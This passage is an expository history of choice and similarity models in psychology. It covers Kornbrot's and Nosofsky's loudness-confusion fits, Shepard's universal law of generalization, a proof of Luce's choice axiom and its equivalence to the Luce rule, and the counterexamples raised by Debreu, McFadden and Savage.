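The similarity choice model is flexible: for eight stimuli, it uses 28 similarities and 7 independent biases to fit the 56 independent probabilities in a confusion matrix. To test it more strictly, Kornbrot used tones that differed only in loudness, so their positions should lie on a single line. Distances along a line add, so if similarity falls exponentially with distance, similarities multiply. The similarity of tones 1 and 3 must then equal the similarity of 1 and 2 times the similarity of 2 and 3. With this restriction, the seven similarities between adjacent tones determine all the others, and the model has only 14 free parameters.

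From ten applicants, she chose as participants the two Columbia undergraduates who did best in an hour of training. They heard one-second tones in half-decibel steps from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels and pressed one of eight keys, with feedback after every response. The steps were small enough to cause many mistakes. One student pressed the correct key less than a third of the time, compared with an eighth expected from guessing.

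Each student worked under two payment schemes. In the neutral condition, students earned 10 points for a correct response and lost 2 for any mistake. In the biased condition, the reward was the same, but they lost 9 points for naming too loud a tone and only 1 for naming too soft a tone. The students responded to the incentive. In the biased condition, one student pressed the softest key 612 times and the loudest 114 times. In a smaller number of neutral trials, the same student pressed the softest key 244 times and the loudest 220 times.

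Kornbrot compared the choice model with a version of Thurstone's model of fluctuating impressions, in which the listener divides the loudness scale into eight regions, one for each key, and payoffs shift the boundaries between regions. With two tones and two keys, the choice model and the logistic version of Thurstone's model are equivalent, but with three or more they make different predictions. Thurstone's model fitted well in both conditions, while the choice model fitted poorly in the neutral condition and very badly in the biased one.

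Nosofsky suspected the exponential curve and refitted the choice model with a Gaussian one:

s(i,j) = e^(−d(i,j)²)

The two curves differ most for stimuli that are either very close together or far apart:

| Distance | Exponential similarity | Gaussian similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Under the Gaussian curve, a person easily confuses close neighbours but almost never distant stimuli. The change greatly improved the fit. The next table gives chi-square, a measure of misfit, for Kornbrot's original models and Nosofsky's refit. The "Expected" column gives the approximate value that chance alone would produce if the model were correct.

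| Condition and student | Expected | Choice, exponential | Choice, Gaussian | Thurstone, normal | Thurstone, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, first | 30 | 56.9 | 35.0 | 40.4 | 36.7 |
| Neutral, second | 21 | 52.6 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 29.1 |
| Biased, first | 23 | 289.0 | 32.4 | 32.1 | 21.9 |
| Biased, second | 20 | 245.5 | 13.1 | 15.5 | 19.6 |

The Gaussian choice model fits slightly better than either Thurstone model in three of the four cases. It has the same 14 free parameters as the exponential version, so extra flexibility does not explain the improvement.

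The first student's biased data show the difference. From the counts, the similarity of tones 1 and 2 is 0.68, and that of tones 2 and 3 is 0.83. The exponential curve therefore predicts a similarity of 0.57 for tones 1 and 3, while the Gaussian predicts 0.33, and the observed similarity is 0.25. Some sets of three tones favour the Gaussian less clearly. For tones 3 and 5, the exponential predicts 0.47 and the Gaussian predicts 0.22, while the observed similarity is 0.33.

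Kornbrot had also checked the parts of the model separately, and her results seemed to show that most of the model's failure came from the biases. The bias towards key 3 relative to key 1 should be the same whether we calculate it directly or in two steps through key 2. She reported that this check failed in 10 of 12 cases in the biased condition, while the corresponding check on similarities failed in only 4. If the biases were the problem, changing the similarity curve should not have helped so much, and Nosofsky did not explain why it did.

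The counts in Kornbrot's appendix suggest that she switched the labels of the two checks. When the checks are recalculated from those counts with her cut-off, the similarity check fails in 11 of 12 cases and the bias check in 4. For the first student's tones 1 to 3, the two estimates of relative bias nearly agree, at 0.27 and 0.23, but the two estimates of similarity are 0.25 and 0.57. The main problem was therefore with similarity, which is the problem the Gaussian curve corrects.

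The refit only partly supports the model, which predicts that payoffs should change the biases but not the distances. The biases did change greatly. In the first student's neutral data, the largest fitted bias was less than twice the smallest, but in the biased condition it was more than 50 times the smallest. However, the fitted distance between the softest and loudest tones also grew, by 25% for one student and 18% for the other. Data from two well-practised listeners and one set of tones are not enough to show which model is correct. Kornbrot found it intriguing that two such different models could fit the same rich data equally well.

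### A universal law of generalization

The shape of the curve is hard to test because we cannot observe distance directly. The errors on the grey cards give similarities of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14. Under the exponential curve, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the cards lie on a line. Under the Gaussian curve, they are 1, 1 and 1.41, so the cards form a right-angled triangle. Both arrangements reproduce the errors perfectly. We can use the data to choose between the curves only if we limit the number of dimensions, as Kornbrot did by assuming that loudness has one.

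In *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, Shepard (1987) proposed that the exponential curve holds very widely. *Generalization* means applying a response learned for one stimulus to another. Shepard argued that its probability decays exponentially, to a good approximation, with the distance between the stimuli in a suitable psychological space. How differences combine into a distance depends on how people perceive the dimensions. If they perceive two dimensions together, such as the lightness and saturation of a colour, the straight-line distance applies, so differences of 3 and 4 make a distance of 5. If they perceive the dimensions separately, such as the size and orientation of a shape, the same differences add up to a distance of 7.

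He also offered a reason for the curve, which Shepard and Kannappan (1990) restate in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Suppose an animal eats a new kind of berry and finds it edible. The berry belongs to some class of edible things, which occupies a "consequential" region of the animal's psychological space. The animal knows that the region contains this berry, but not the region's size, shape or exact location. For the animal, the probability that another berry is edible is the probability that the same region contains both berries.

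On a single dimension, the region is an interval of some length L. If every position that includes the first berry is equally likely, the probability that the interval also includes a berry at distance d is 1 − d/L, or zero once d exceeds L. This probability falls in a straight line rather than exponentially, but the animal does not know L and has to average over the possible lengths. If lengths of 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely, the averages at distances 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.42, 0.17, 0.08 and 0. The average falls steeply at first because small intervals soon stop contributing, then flattens because only the large ones remain. If the probability density of L is L × e^(−L), the average is exactly e^(−d). Other plausible distributions give similar curves, but the derivation depends on what the animal assumes about sizes.

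Shepard and Kannappan add that the curve should change as the animal learns more. Once it has tried many berries and knows where the edible ones lie, its responses should follow the actual probability that a berry is edible. The exponential law therefore applies mainly to generalization from little experience.

Nosofsky's Gaussian results were a difficulty for a universal law. Shepard had replied in 1986 that failing to tell two stimuli apart is different from generalizing between them. An animal that generalizes can see that two berries differ and still judge that they belong together. Nosofsky's stimuli were similar enough that people often could not distinguish them, so Shepard suggested that the Gaussian curve reflected noise in perception and memory.

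The psychologist Daniel Ennis turned this suggestion into a mathematical model in 1988. In it, the same stimulus is represented at a slightly different point in psychological space each time, with normally distributed variation. Similarity between any two points decays exponentially with distance, but the errors reflect an average over all the points where the stimuli might be represented. The resulting curve looks Gaussian when the stimuli are close together compared with the noise, and stays exponential when they are far apart, because the noise then matters little. Nosofsky found the proposal highly promising but noted that nobody had yet tested how accurately it fitted data.

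He had earlier noticed a different pattern across several sets of data, in which the exponential curve fitted better when people were still learning the responses and the Gaussian fitted better when they had practised until they stopped improving. Feedback could not account for the difference in the way Shepard's 1958 derivation would have suggested, because Kornbrot's listeners received feedback on every trial and still produced a Gaussian curve. Noise may explain it instead, because most of a well-practised person's remaining errors may come from perception, while a beginner also makes errors of memory and inference.

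Later evidence supports the exponential curve where the stimuli are easy to distinguish. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that the responses of honeybees searching for a reward near a landmark fell off exponentially with changes in both distance from the landmark and direction to it. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, describes the exponential as the typical pattern and the Gaussian as a common exception, so the law is not universal across all kinds of error.

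### A ratio without a theory of preference

Shepard's model and Luce's both give each available response a positive strength and divide it by the sum of the strengths to get its probability. If we treat minus the distance, −d, as a utility, the corresponding value is e^(−d), and the log-odds between two keys are the difference between their distances from the card. Because the two models share this form, machine-learning researchers later named a rule for choosing among actions after both men.

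The strengths mean different things, however. When the light card appears, the light key is stronger than the dark key because it is correct and the dark card looks different. When the dark card appears, the order reverses. The woman does not prefer either key, and a single number per key could not describe all three rows of her confusion matrix. The response bias is closest to a value in Luce's sense, since each key's bias is the same whichever card appears, but it describes her tendency to press the key, not how much she likes it.

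Shepard also assumed the ratio instead of deriving it from a more basic condition on behaviour. If the experimenter removes the dark card and its key, and the distance between the other two cards stays at 1, the formula predicts that the woman will press the light key for the light card 73% of the time, up from 67%. The odds of the light key over the medium key would still be 2.7 to 1. That is a substantial prediction about behaviour on a smaller menu, but in Shepard's model it is a by-product of making each row add up to 1. None of his three assumptions concerns how choice probabilities change with the menu.

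## Luce's axiom and the derivation of the value scale, 1956 to 1959

Luce began by asking how a person's choice probabilities change when the menu changes, which Shepard's assumptions leave open. His choice axiom restricts that change, and the ratio that Shepard had assumed follows from it as a theorem.

### How the axiom arose

Luce trained as a mathematician. He wrote his doctoral thesis on semigroups, a topic in abstract algebra, and his first paper, from 1949, defined a clique in a social network mathematically (Batchelder, 2012, *Duncan Luce 1925-2012*). He became interested in decision theory at Columbia University between 1954 and 1957. He and Howard Raiffa wrote *Games and Decisions* (1957), an early book on game theory.

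In 1956 Luce published a theory of preference for people who cannot tell similar options apart. Suppose someone likes her coffee unsweetened but does not notice a single grain of sugar. She is indifferent between a cup with no sugar and a cup with one grain, between one grain and two, and so on, yet she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to one with a full spoon. Luce called a preference ordering with this kind of indifference a *semiorder*. Horan (2018) points out in *Threshold Luce Rules* that the theory does not predict which cup she takes when she is indifferent. The choice axiom does constrain such choices, and Horan regards the two theories as different ways to describe people's imperfect ability to tell utilities apart.

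In his autobiography, Luce traced the axiom to the winter of 1956–57 and to his interest in utility theory and psychophysical scaling, the measurement of sensations from people's judgments. He set it out in a 1957 report. That summer the philosopher Patrick Suppes ran a six-week institute on formal theory at Stanford University for about 40 young researchers with strong mathematical backgrounds. Luce was one of five leaders of the psychology seminars, along with George Miller and Noam Chomsky.

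The psychologist Richard Atkinson recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering R. Duncan Luce* that Luce had sent him the manuscript several weeks before the institute. Atkinson thought it read like Euclid and ordered copies for everyone. The secretary who made them used a red binder, and the participants soon called the manuscript "the little red book". Suppes at first thought the axioms were too simple to be right, and argued with Luce for a long time before changing his mind.

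According to Batchelder, Luce offered the axiom as a deliberately simple assumption with many testable consequences, not as the correct theory of choice. He wanted researchers to be able to see which part of the theory needed more work when one of those consequences failed. Luce's 1959 book, *Individual Choice Behavior*, derives testable consequences of the axiom for paired comparisons, Fechner's scaling, signal detection, utility and learning.

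### The two parts of the axiom

Let P(x, T) be the probability that a person chooses option x from menu T, and let P(S, T) be the probability that her choice from T is one of the options in a smaller set S. P(S, T) is the sum of P(x, T) over the options x in S. The woman in the office kitchen takes coffee, tea and juice with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If T is the menu of all three drinks and S is {coffee, tea}, then P(S, T) is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

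Part (i) of the axiom applies if no pairwise choice is certain, which means that for any two options in T, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. For any R inside S, and S inside T, it requires that

P(R, T) = P(S, T) × P(R, S)

If R is coffee alone, the equation becomes 0.6 = 0.8 × P(coffee, {coffee, tea}), so she should take coffee with probability 0.75 when the juice runs out.

This figure is a testable prediction, although it may look like a truism. In 100 mornings with all three drinks available, she takes a hot drink 80 times, and 60 of those drinks are coffee. By definition, the conditional probability that she takes coffee, given that she takes a hot drink, is 60/80, or 0.75. But P(coffee, {coffee, tea}) applies to mornings when the kitchen has no juice, and she could choose differently on those mornings without violating probability theory. The axiom equates the two numbers,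 and observation could show that they differ.

Part (ii) applies if T contains an option x that she never chooses over some other option y in T. We can then delete x from the menu without affecting the other probabilities:

P(R, T) = P(R without x, T without x)

Suppose the kitchen also has yesterday's coffee, which she never takes if she can have fresh coffee. When both coffees, tea and juice are available, she still takes fresh coffee, tea and juice with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. On a morning without fresh coffee, she might sometimes take the old coffee instead of juice. Horan notes that Luce, in 2008, called the second part of the axiom "often ignored".

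### The proof

Let T be the full menu. Suppose that T has finitely many options, that no option in T is always chosen over another when only those two are offered, and that part (i) holds for T and every smaller menu. We can then derive the values in six steps.

1. Take any two options x and y, and let S be the pair {x, y}. Applying part (i) first to x and then to y gives

   P(x, T) = P(x, {x, y}) × [P(x, T) + P(y, T)]

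   P(y, T) = P(y, {x, y}) × [P(x, T) + P(y, T)]

2. Every option has a positive probability on T. If P(x, T) were zero, the first equation would make the sum in brackets zero, because P(x, {x, y}) is positive. P(y, T) would then be zero as well. The same argument works for every other option y, so all the probabilities on T would be zero, which is impossible because they add up to 1.

3. We can therefore divide the first equation by the second. The brackets cancel, which leaves

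   P(x, T) / P(y, T) = P(x, {x, y}) / P(y, {x, y})

The odds of choosing x over y are the same on the full menu as when only those two are offered. The argument works for any menu that contains both options, so their odds do not depend on what else is on the menu, a result called the *constant-ratio property*.

4. Define the value of each option as its probability on the full menu, v(x) = P(x, T).

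5. Now take any menu S inside T and any option x in S. By step 3, the odds of each option y over x are the same on S as on T, so P(y, S) / P(x, S) = v(y) / v(x). Add up these equations for every y in S, including x itself. The probabilities on S add up to 1, so the left side becomes 1 / P(x, S), and the right side becomes the total value of S divided by v(x). Turning both sides upside down gives

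   P(x, S) = v(x) / Σ v(y)

   where the sum runs over every option y in S. This is the *Luce rule*.

6. Suppose another set of positive numbers, w, also satisfies the Luce rule. The odds of x over y on the full menu then equal both v(x) / v(y) and w(x) / w(y), so w(x) / v(x) equals w(y) / v(y). This ratio is the same for every option. If we call it k, then w(x) = k × v(x). Conversely, multiplying all the values by the same positive number changes nothing, because the number cancels in the Luce rule. The values are therefore unique up to a common multiplier.

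The converse is also true, so the axiom and the rule are equivalent for menus without certain choices. If positive values exist and a person follows the Luce rule, write v(R), v(S) and v(T) for the total values of R, S and T. Then

P(S, T) × P(R, S) = v(S)/v(T) × v(R)/v(S) = v(R)/v(T) = P(R, T)

which is part (i).

Steps 1 to 5 are a representation theorem in the sense Suppes described, and step 6 is the uniqueness theorem. Together they make value a ratio scale and fix utility up to an added constant.

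### A worked example and a failure

Another colleague takes coffee, tea and juice with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when all three are available. If she satisfies the axiom, we can give the drinks values of 5, 3 and 2 and calculate her probabilities on every smaller menu:

| Menu | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Coffee, tea | 0.625 | 0.375 | – |
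| Coffee, juice | 0.714 | – | 0.286 |
| Tea, juice | – | 0.600 | 0.400 |

If the coffee runs out, the remaining total value is 5, so she takes tea with probability 3/5 and juice with probability 2/5. Both probabilities double, and the odds of tea over juice stay at 3 to 2. We can check part (i) for tea with two subsets. Using {tea, juice} gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and using {coffee, tea} gives 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3.

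The same calculation works when the menu grows. If the kitchen adds cocoa, which has a value of 5 for her, the total value rises to 15, and her probabilities for coffee, tea and juice each fall by a third, to 0.333, 0.2 and 0.133. They fall by the same proportion even if cocoa is a closer substitute for coffee than for juice. The economist Gérard Debreu criticized this implication in 1960.

A different person might have these probabilities:

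| Menu | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Coffee, tea | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Coffee, juice | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| Tea, juice | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The table satisfies regularity, since adding a third drink never raises the probability of either of the first two. But step 1 of the proof fails for this table. With S = {coffee, tea}, part (i) predicts that she takes coffee from the full menu with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but she takes it with probability 0.5. The odds of coffee over tea are even on the pair and 5 to 3 on the full menu.

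We could still carry out step 4 and assign values of 5, 3 and 2 from the first row, but these would wrongly predict that she takes coffee over tea with probability 0.625. We could instead fit the three pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model does perfectly with values of 3, 3 and 2. Those values would then predict 0.375 for coffee on the full menu instead of 0.5, so no single set of values fits both the pairs and the full menu.

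The pairs in this table satisfy the product rule, so the failure appears only when we compare menus of different sizes. The same is true of the colleague with values of 4, 2 and 1 if she chooses among three drinks by comparing two at random and then comparing the winner with the third. Her odds of choosing coffee over tea are 2 to 1 when only those two are offered and about 2.1 to 1 when all three are. This violates the axiom, but an experimenter would need thousands of choices to detect the difference.

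### Value as a summary of choices

The proof starts from choice probabilities and introduces values only at step 4, where a value is just another name for the probability of choosing an option from the full menu. Saying that the colleague takes coffee half the time because coffee has a value of 5 out of 10 would be circular, since we got the 5 from how often she takes it.

The theorem is informative because it constrains choices from other menus. Two independent probabilities for the menu of three drinks determine the probabilities for all three pairs. An experimenter can test those predictions without assuming anything about the mental process behind the choices.

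Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, contrasts Luce's axiom, which constrains observable probabilities, with Thurstone's theory, which postulates an unobserved psychological process and derives the probabilities from it. In Thurstone's theory, a person picks coffee because her response to it is stronger at that moment. Luce's theorem doesn't explain why she picks it, and quite different processes can satisfy the axiom. The colleague might like coffee more than tea. Or she might keep a bag with five coffee tokens, three tea tokens and two juice tokens, draw one each morning, and draw again if the kitchen has run out of that drink. Her choices would fit values of 5, 3 and 2 perfectly on every menu, even if she liked all three drinks equally.

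The uniqueness of the values also depends on the formula. If the Luce rule used the square root of each number, values of 25, 9 and 4 would reproduce the colleague's choices just as well as 5, 3 and 2. Her choices establish that the odds of coffee over tea are 5 to 3 on every menu, but treating those odds as the ratio of the two values is a convention for writing them down.

Luce (1962) later described the values, which are the parameters of his choice model, as "unobservable". He proved that the model is equivalent to a condition that involves only observable quantities, so researchers can test the model without first estimating any values.

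Real records usually lack many of the menus that the proof uses. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, give a condition that works for whatever menus a record happens to contain. Suppose we have seen the colleague choose only from {coffee, tea, juice}, {tea, cocoa} and {coffee, cocoa}. We have never seen her choose between coffee and tea alone, but we can still go round a circle of the three drinks coffee, tea and cocoa:

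- In one direction, multiply her probabilities of taking coffee from the menu of three, tea over cocoa, and cocoa over coffee.
- In the other direction, multiply her probabilities of taking tea from the menu of three, cocoa over tea, and coffee over cocoa.

The Luce rule requires the two products to be equal. If she chooses coffee and tea from the menu of three with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and tea over cocoa with probability 0.6, the products are equal only if she chooses coffee over cocoa with probability 5/7, or about 0.714. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that a record fits the Luce rule exactly when the products are equal for every such circle.

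### Three conditions with one name

Economists usually call the constant-ratio property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Two other well-known conditions have the same name, and they concern different situations.

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the name in 1951 for a condition on group decisions. A voting rule combines individual rankings into a group ranking, and Arrow required the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat, whose rankings form Condorcet's circle, give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Coffee and tea then tie at 3 points each. Now Ben, who ranked tea over juice over coffee, moves juice to last place. Nobody has changed their preference between coffee and tea, but coffee now has 4 points and tea has 3, so this voting rule violates Arrow's condition.

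The mathematician John Nash had introduced a different condition, which later acquired the same name, in his 1950 theory of bargaining. If two people would settle on one agreement from a set of possible agreements, they should settle on the same one when some of the others are no longer possible. The equivalent for one person is that if she picks coffee from three drinks, she should still pick coffee when one of the other two runs out.

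| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's | How people rank other options | The group's ranking of two options |
| Nash's | Options other than the chosen one disappear | The choice |
| Constant-ratio property | Other options appear or disappear | The odds between two options |

Neither Arrow's condition nor Nash's involves probabilities, and a person can satisfy something close to Nash's condition while violating the constant-ratio property. In the table that violates the axiom, coffee is the most frequent choice on the full menu, and removing a drink never makes another drink more popular than coffee. But removing juice changes the odds of coffee over tea from 5:3 to even.

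Luce considered his axiom a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. The comparison makes most sense for another condition Arrow studied, which concerns how one consistent person chooses from different menus. Whether rationality requires the probabilistic version is a separate question.

### Options with zero probability

Some pairwise choices are certain, or nearly so. Horan, in *Extended Luce Rules*, cites two of Luce's examples. One is a choice between two gambles for the same prize, one of which has a lower chance of winning. The other is a choice between two bundles of goods, one of which contains less of everything. Many later writers, including Yellott, avoid the issue by assuming that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

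The Luce rule cannot produce a probability of zero from positive values. Giving an option a value of zero does not solve the problem, because a person would then never choose it over anything with a positive value. Suppose the winner of an office raffle can take a $10 note, a $5 note or a cinema ticket. She always takes $10 over $5, but she takes $10 over the ticket 60% of the time and the ticket over $5 60% of the time. Giving the $5 note a value of zero would explain why she never takes it over $10, but would wrongly imply that she never takes it over the ticket.

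If part (i) applied to this menu, it would lead to a contradiction:

- With S = {$10, $5}, she never takes $5 from S, so she never takes it from the full menu.
- With S = {ticket, $5}, her probability of taking $5 from the full menu is 0.4 times her probability of taking either the ticket or $5. Since the result must be zero, she never takes the ticket from the full menu either.
- With S = {$10, ticket}, she always takes something in S from the full menu, so her probability of taking the ticket must be the same on S as on the full menu, which is zero.

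But she takes the ticket over the $10 note 40% of the time. If part (i) applied to every menu, it would allow certainty only if a person's options fell into tiers. She would never take an option from a lower tier when a higher one was available, and she would follow the Luce rule within the highest tier on the menu. Horan cites proofs of this by Lindberg and by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. The raffle prizes do not form tiers, because the ticket would have to share a tier with both notes, which belong in different tiers.

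Luce's axiom avoids the contradiction because part (i) does not apply to menus where one option is always chosen over another. Part (ii) applies instead and removes the $5 note from the full menu, so she takes $10 with probability 0.6 and the ticket with probability 0.4, as she does when offered only those two. The constant-ratio property no longer holds on every menu, because the odds of $5 over the ticket are 2 to 3 when only those two are offered but zero when the $10 note is added.

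Some critics at the time thought Luce had handled zeros in a "distinctly artificial manner". Horan's results make part (ii) look much less arbitrary. His *Threshold Luce Rules* describes a person who first discards every option clearly worse than another on the menu, then applies the Luce rule to the rest.

The raffle winner fits this description. Her odds are 3 to 2 for $10 over the ticket and 3 to 2 for the ticket over $5, so the values of $10, the ticket and $5 are 9, 6 and 4. If she discards anything worth less than half as much as the best option available, she discards $5 when $10 is available, because 4 is less than 4.5. She keeps $5 when the only alternative is the ticket, because 4 is more than 3. The first stage resembles the semiorder Luce had published in 1956, since she always rejects the worse of two options that are far apart in value but wavers between options that are close.

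The cut-off does not have to be a fixed fraction. Horan proves that a person's choice probabilities fit a two-stage rule of this general type exactly when they satisfy both parts of the choice axiom and one further condition from Luce's book. That condition applies to any three options A, B and C where she chooses A over B, and B over C, at least half the time each. If either choice is certain, she must also be certain to choose A over C.

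The choice axiom alone does not guarantee this. Horan gives an example in which A, B and C have values of 3, 2 and 1. The person takes A over B 60% of the time and always takes B over C, but takes A over C only 75% of the time. These choices satisfy both parts of the choice axiom. But no cut-off based on her values could explain why she discards C when the alternative is B and keeps it when the alternative is A, which has a higher value than B.

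When one option is always chosen over another, we can't learn the ratio of their values from that choice alone. The choice between $10 and $5 gives no finite odds, and we found their ratio of 9 to 4 only by comparing each amount with the ticket. If no chain of uncertain choices connects two options, their ratio remains unknown. Suppose someone wavers among several drinks and among several cars, but would take any car over any drink. Her choices determine the relative values of the drinks and the relative values of the cars, but not the value of a car relative to a drink.

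Luce dealt with this problem in the theorem that follows his main result. He assumed that a chain of uncertain choices connects every pair of options, which he thought reasonable when some options differ only slightly, such as cups of coffee that each have one more grain of sugar than the last. The theorem then gives a single value scale for all the options. But it gives the Luce rule only for menus without certain choices, and Horan's two-stage rule covers the other menus. Horan complains that this theorem has been overlooked in much of the recent work on Luce rules with zero probabilities.

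An option that is never chosen in an experiment may still have a nonzero probability of being chosen. If a person chooses an option 2% of the time, the chance that she never chooses it in 20 trials is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Luce mentioned small samples as a possible reason for zero counts. The experimenter has to decide whether the probability is zero, because part (i) of Luce's axiom applies to a menu if the probability is 0.02, and part (ii) applies if it is 0.

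Economists face the same difficulty with purchase records, which almost always include products that nobody bought. According to Horan, economists have usually either grouped these products with the option of buying nothing or assigned them very small probabilities instead of zero. Both methods bias the estimates.

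## Counterexamples and experiments, 1960 to 1977

Debreu criticized the axiom in a 1960 review of *Individual Choice Behavior*, using a short example about a music lover. The example involves ordinary options that people choose often, so part (ii) of the axiom, which deals with options nobody chooses, does not answer his criticism.

### Two recordings of one symphony

A listener can hear one of the recordings on offer. One is Debussy's string quartet. The other two are both of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors, F and K. Debreu supposed that the listener chooses between pairs of recordings with these probabilities:

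| Menu | Debussy | Beethoven under F | Beethoven under K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debussy, Beethoven under F | 3/5 | 2/5 | – |
| Debussy, Beethoven under K | 3/5 | – | 2/5 |
| Both Beethovens | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Luce rule fits these menus exactly with values of 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven. On the menu of all three, it gives Debussy a probability of 3/7, or 43%, and the two Beethovens together 57%. Under the rule, then, adding a second, almost interchangeable Beethoven recording switches the listener's preference from Debussy to Beethoven. With ten Beethoven recordings, the probability of Debussy would fall to 3/23, or 13%. It seems far more likely that the listener would still choose Debussy about 60% of the time and split the other 40% among the Beethoven recordings.

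Debreu expected the reply that he had defined the options badly, and that the listener really has two options, Debussy and Beethoven. He asked how far one could redefine options to fit the axiom before the axiom became a tautology. If we may merge options whenever the axiom fails, no observation can count against it. A useful theory would need a rule, set in advance, for which options to merge. Luce's theory can't provide one because it assigns each option only a value, which doesn't show which other options it resembles.

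### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Daniel McFadden gave the problem its most familiar form in 1974. A traveller is indifferent between driving to work and taking a blue bus, and chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one. The traveller does not care about colour, so the choice between any two of the three options is even. The three values are therefore equal, and the Luce rule predicts that the traveller will now take each option with probability 1/3. The extra bus would cut driving from 50% to 33%. More plausibly, the traveller will go on driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, which changes the odds of the car over the blue bus from even to 2:1.

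The Bradley-Terry model exactly fits all three pairs in this example, as it does Debreu's pairs. The choice axiom fails only on the menu of three. Paired comparisons can refute the Luce rule by violating the product rule, but even a perfect fit to the pairs doesn't test whether the choice axiom holds for larger menus.

Tversky had already stated the general pattern in 1972 as a hypothesis, which Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, express as an inequality. Suppose x and y are similar and z is unlike both. When y joins the menu {x, z}, x should lose proportionally more than z does:

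P(x, {x, z}) > P(x, T) / [P(x, T) + P(z, T)]

where T is the menu of all three. In the bus example, the blue bus has half the choices when its only rival is the car. Once the red bus arrives, the blue bus has 0.25 / 0.75, or a third, of the choices that go to either it or the car. This is the *similarity effect*, and the Luce rule rules it out, because it requires the two sides to be equal.

Traffic figures alone can't show that individuals behave this way. Suppose half the commuters in a town value the car at 99 and each bus at 1, and the other half value the car at 1 and each bus at 99. Every commuter follows the Luce rule. Across the town, commuters still split evenly between any two options, but when all three are available, 49% drive and about 25% take each bus. The similarity effect in pooled choices is therefore compatible with Luce's theory of individuals. Tversky meant his hypothesis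 to apply to individuals, so testing it requires repeated choices by the same person.

### Luce's replies

Luce's book had already allowed that people may decide in stages, and that the axiom might hold at each stage but not for the whole decision. Debreu's listener may first choose between Debussy and Beethoven, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and then choose between the two conductors if the composer is Beethoven. The listener follows the Luce rule at both stages and ends up choosing the Debussy recording with probability 0.6 and each Beethoven recording with probability 0.2. This answers Debreu's objection only if we know the stages beforehand. Economists later built such stages into nested logit models, or allowed the noise in similar options' utilities to be correlated.

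In 1965 Luce and Suppes replied more broadly that examples like Debreu's count against all the theories of preference then available. They argued that a successful theory would need some mathematical structure over the options to represent which ones can substitute for each other.

They also published an example that the statistician L. J. Savage had sent to Luce. Suppose a boy is equally likely to choose a pony or a bicycle, and 99% of the time he chooses a bicycle with a speedometer over an otherwise identical one without it. By the product rule, the odds of the better bicycle over the pony are 99 × 1, so he should choose it over the pony 99% of the time too. But a speedometer is a small improvement, and a boy who could not decide between a pony and a bicycle will probably still find it hard to decide. Unlike the two-bus example, this one violates the Luce rule on menus of two.

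### One number per option

Savage's example also rules out many models other than Luce's. The psychologist David Krantz introduced the relevant condition in 1964. Choices satisfy *simple scalability* if each option has a single number, u, and the probability of choosing an option depends only on the numbers of the options on the menu:

P(x, {x, y, …, z}) = F(u(x), u(y), …, u(z))

F can be any function that rises with the chosen option's number and falls as its rivals' numbers rise, and it can differ between menus of two and three. The Luce rule is one such function, and Thurstone's Case V leads to another. If simple scalability fails, no formula that gives each option one fixed number will work, so we cannot repair the model by replacing the ratio with a normal curve or taking square roots of the values.

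The bus example violates simple scalability. Since every pair is even, the car and the two buses must have the same number, and therefore the same probability on the menu of three. A model with a different F for menus of three could fit Debreu's own figures, though, because probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the full menu keep Debussy ahead of each Beethoven, as in the pairs. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, retell the example with Beethoven slightly ahead in the pair and Debussy ahead on the menu of three, a reversal that no fixed numbers can produce.

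Simple scalability has a consequence for choices between two options that experimenters can test without estimating scale values. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, her probability of choosing A over C must be at least as large as the larger of those two probabilities. This condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*, is weaker than the product rule. If she chooses A over B and B over C 75% of the time each, the product rule requires her to choose A over C exactly 90% of the time, while strong stochastic transitivity requires only 75% or more.

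Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that a single number for each option can account for a person's choices between pairs if and only if, whenever she chooses A over some rival C more often than she chooses B over C, she also chooses A over every other rival at least as often as she chooses B over it. If her relative liking for A and B depends on which option they are compared with, she has no single number for each.

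### What the experiments found

The earliest test favoured Luce. In 1957 Frank Clarke studied how listeners confuse speech sounds heard through noise. He measured a confusion matrix for a larger set of sounds, deleted some of the sounds, and rescaled each row to add up to 1 again. This *constant-ratio rule* is the same calculation that takes the woman with the grey cards from 67% to 73% correct on the light card when the dark card is removed. It predicted listeners' confusions well when Clarke tested them on the smaller sets.

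The Luce rule predicted choices between gambles less well. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak tested its predicted proportions in 1963. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reports that the choices violated these proportions but satisfied regularity, the weaker condition that adding an option never raises the probability of another.

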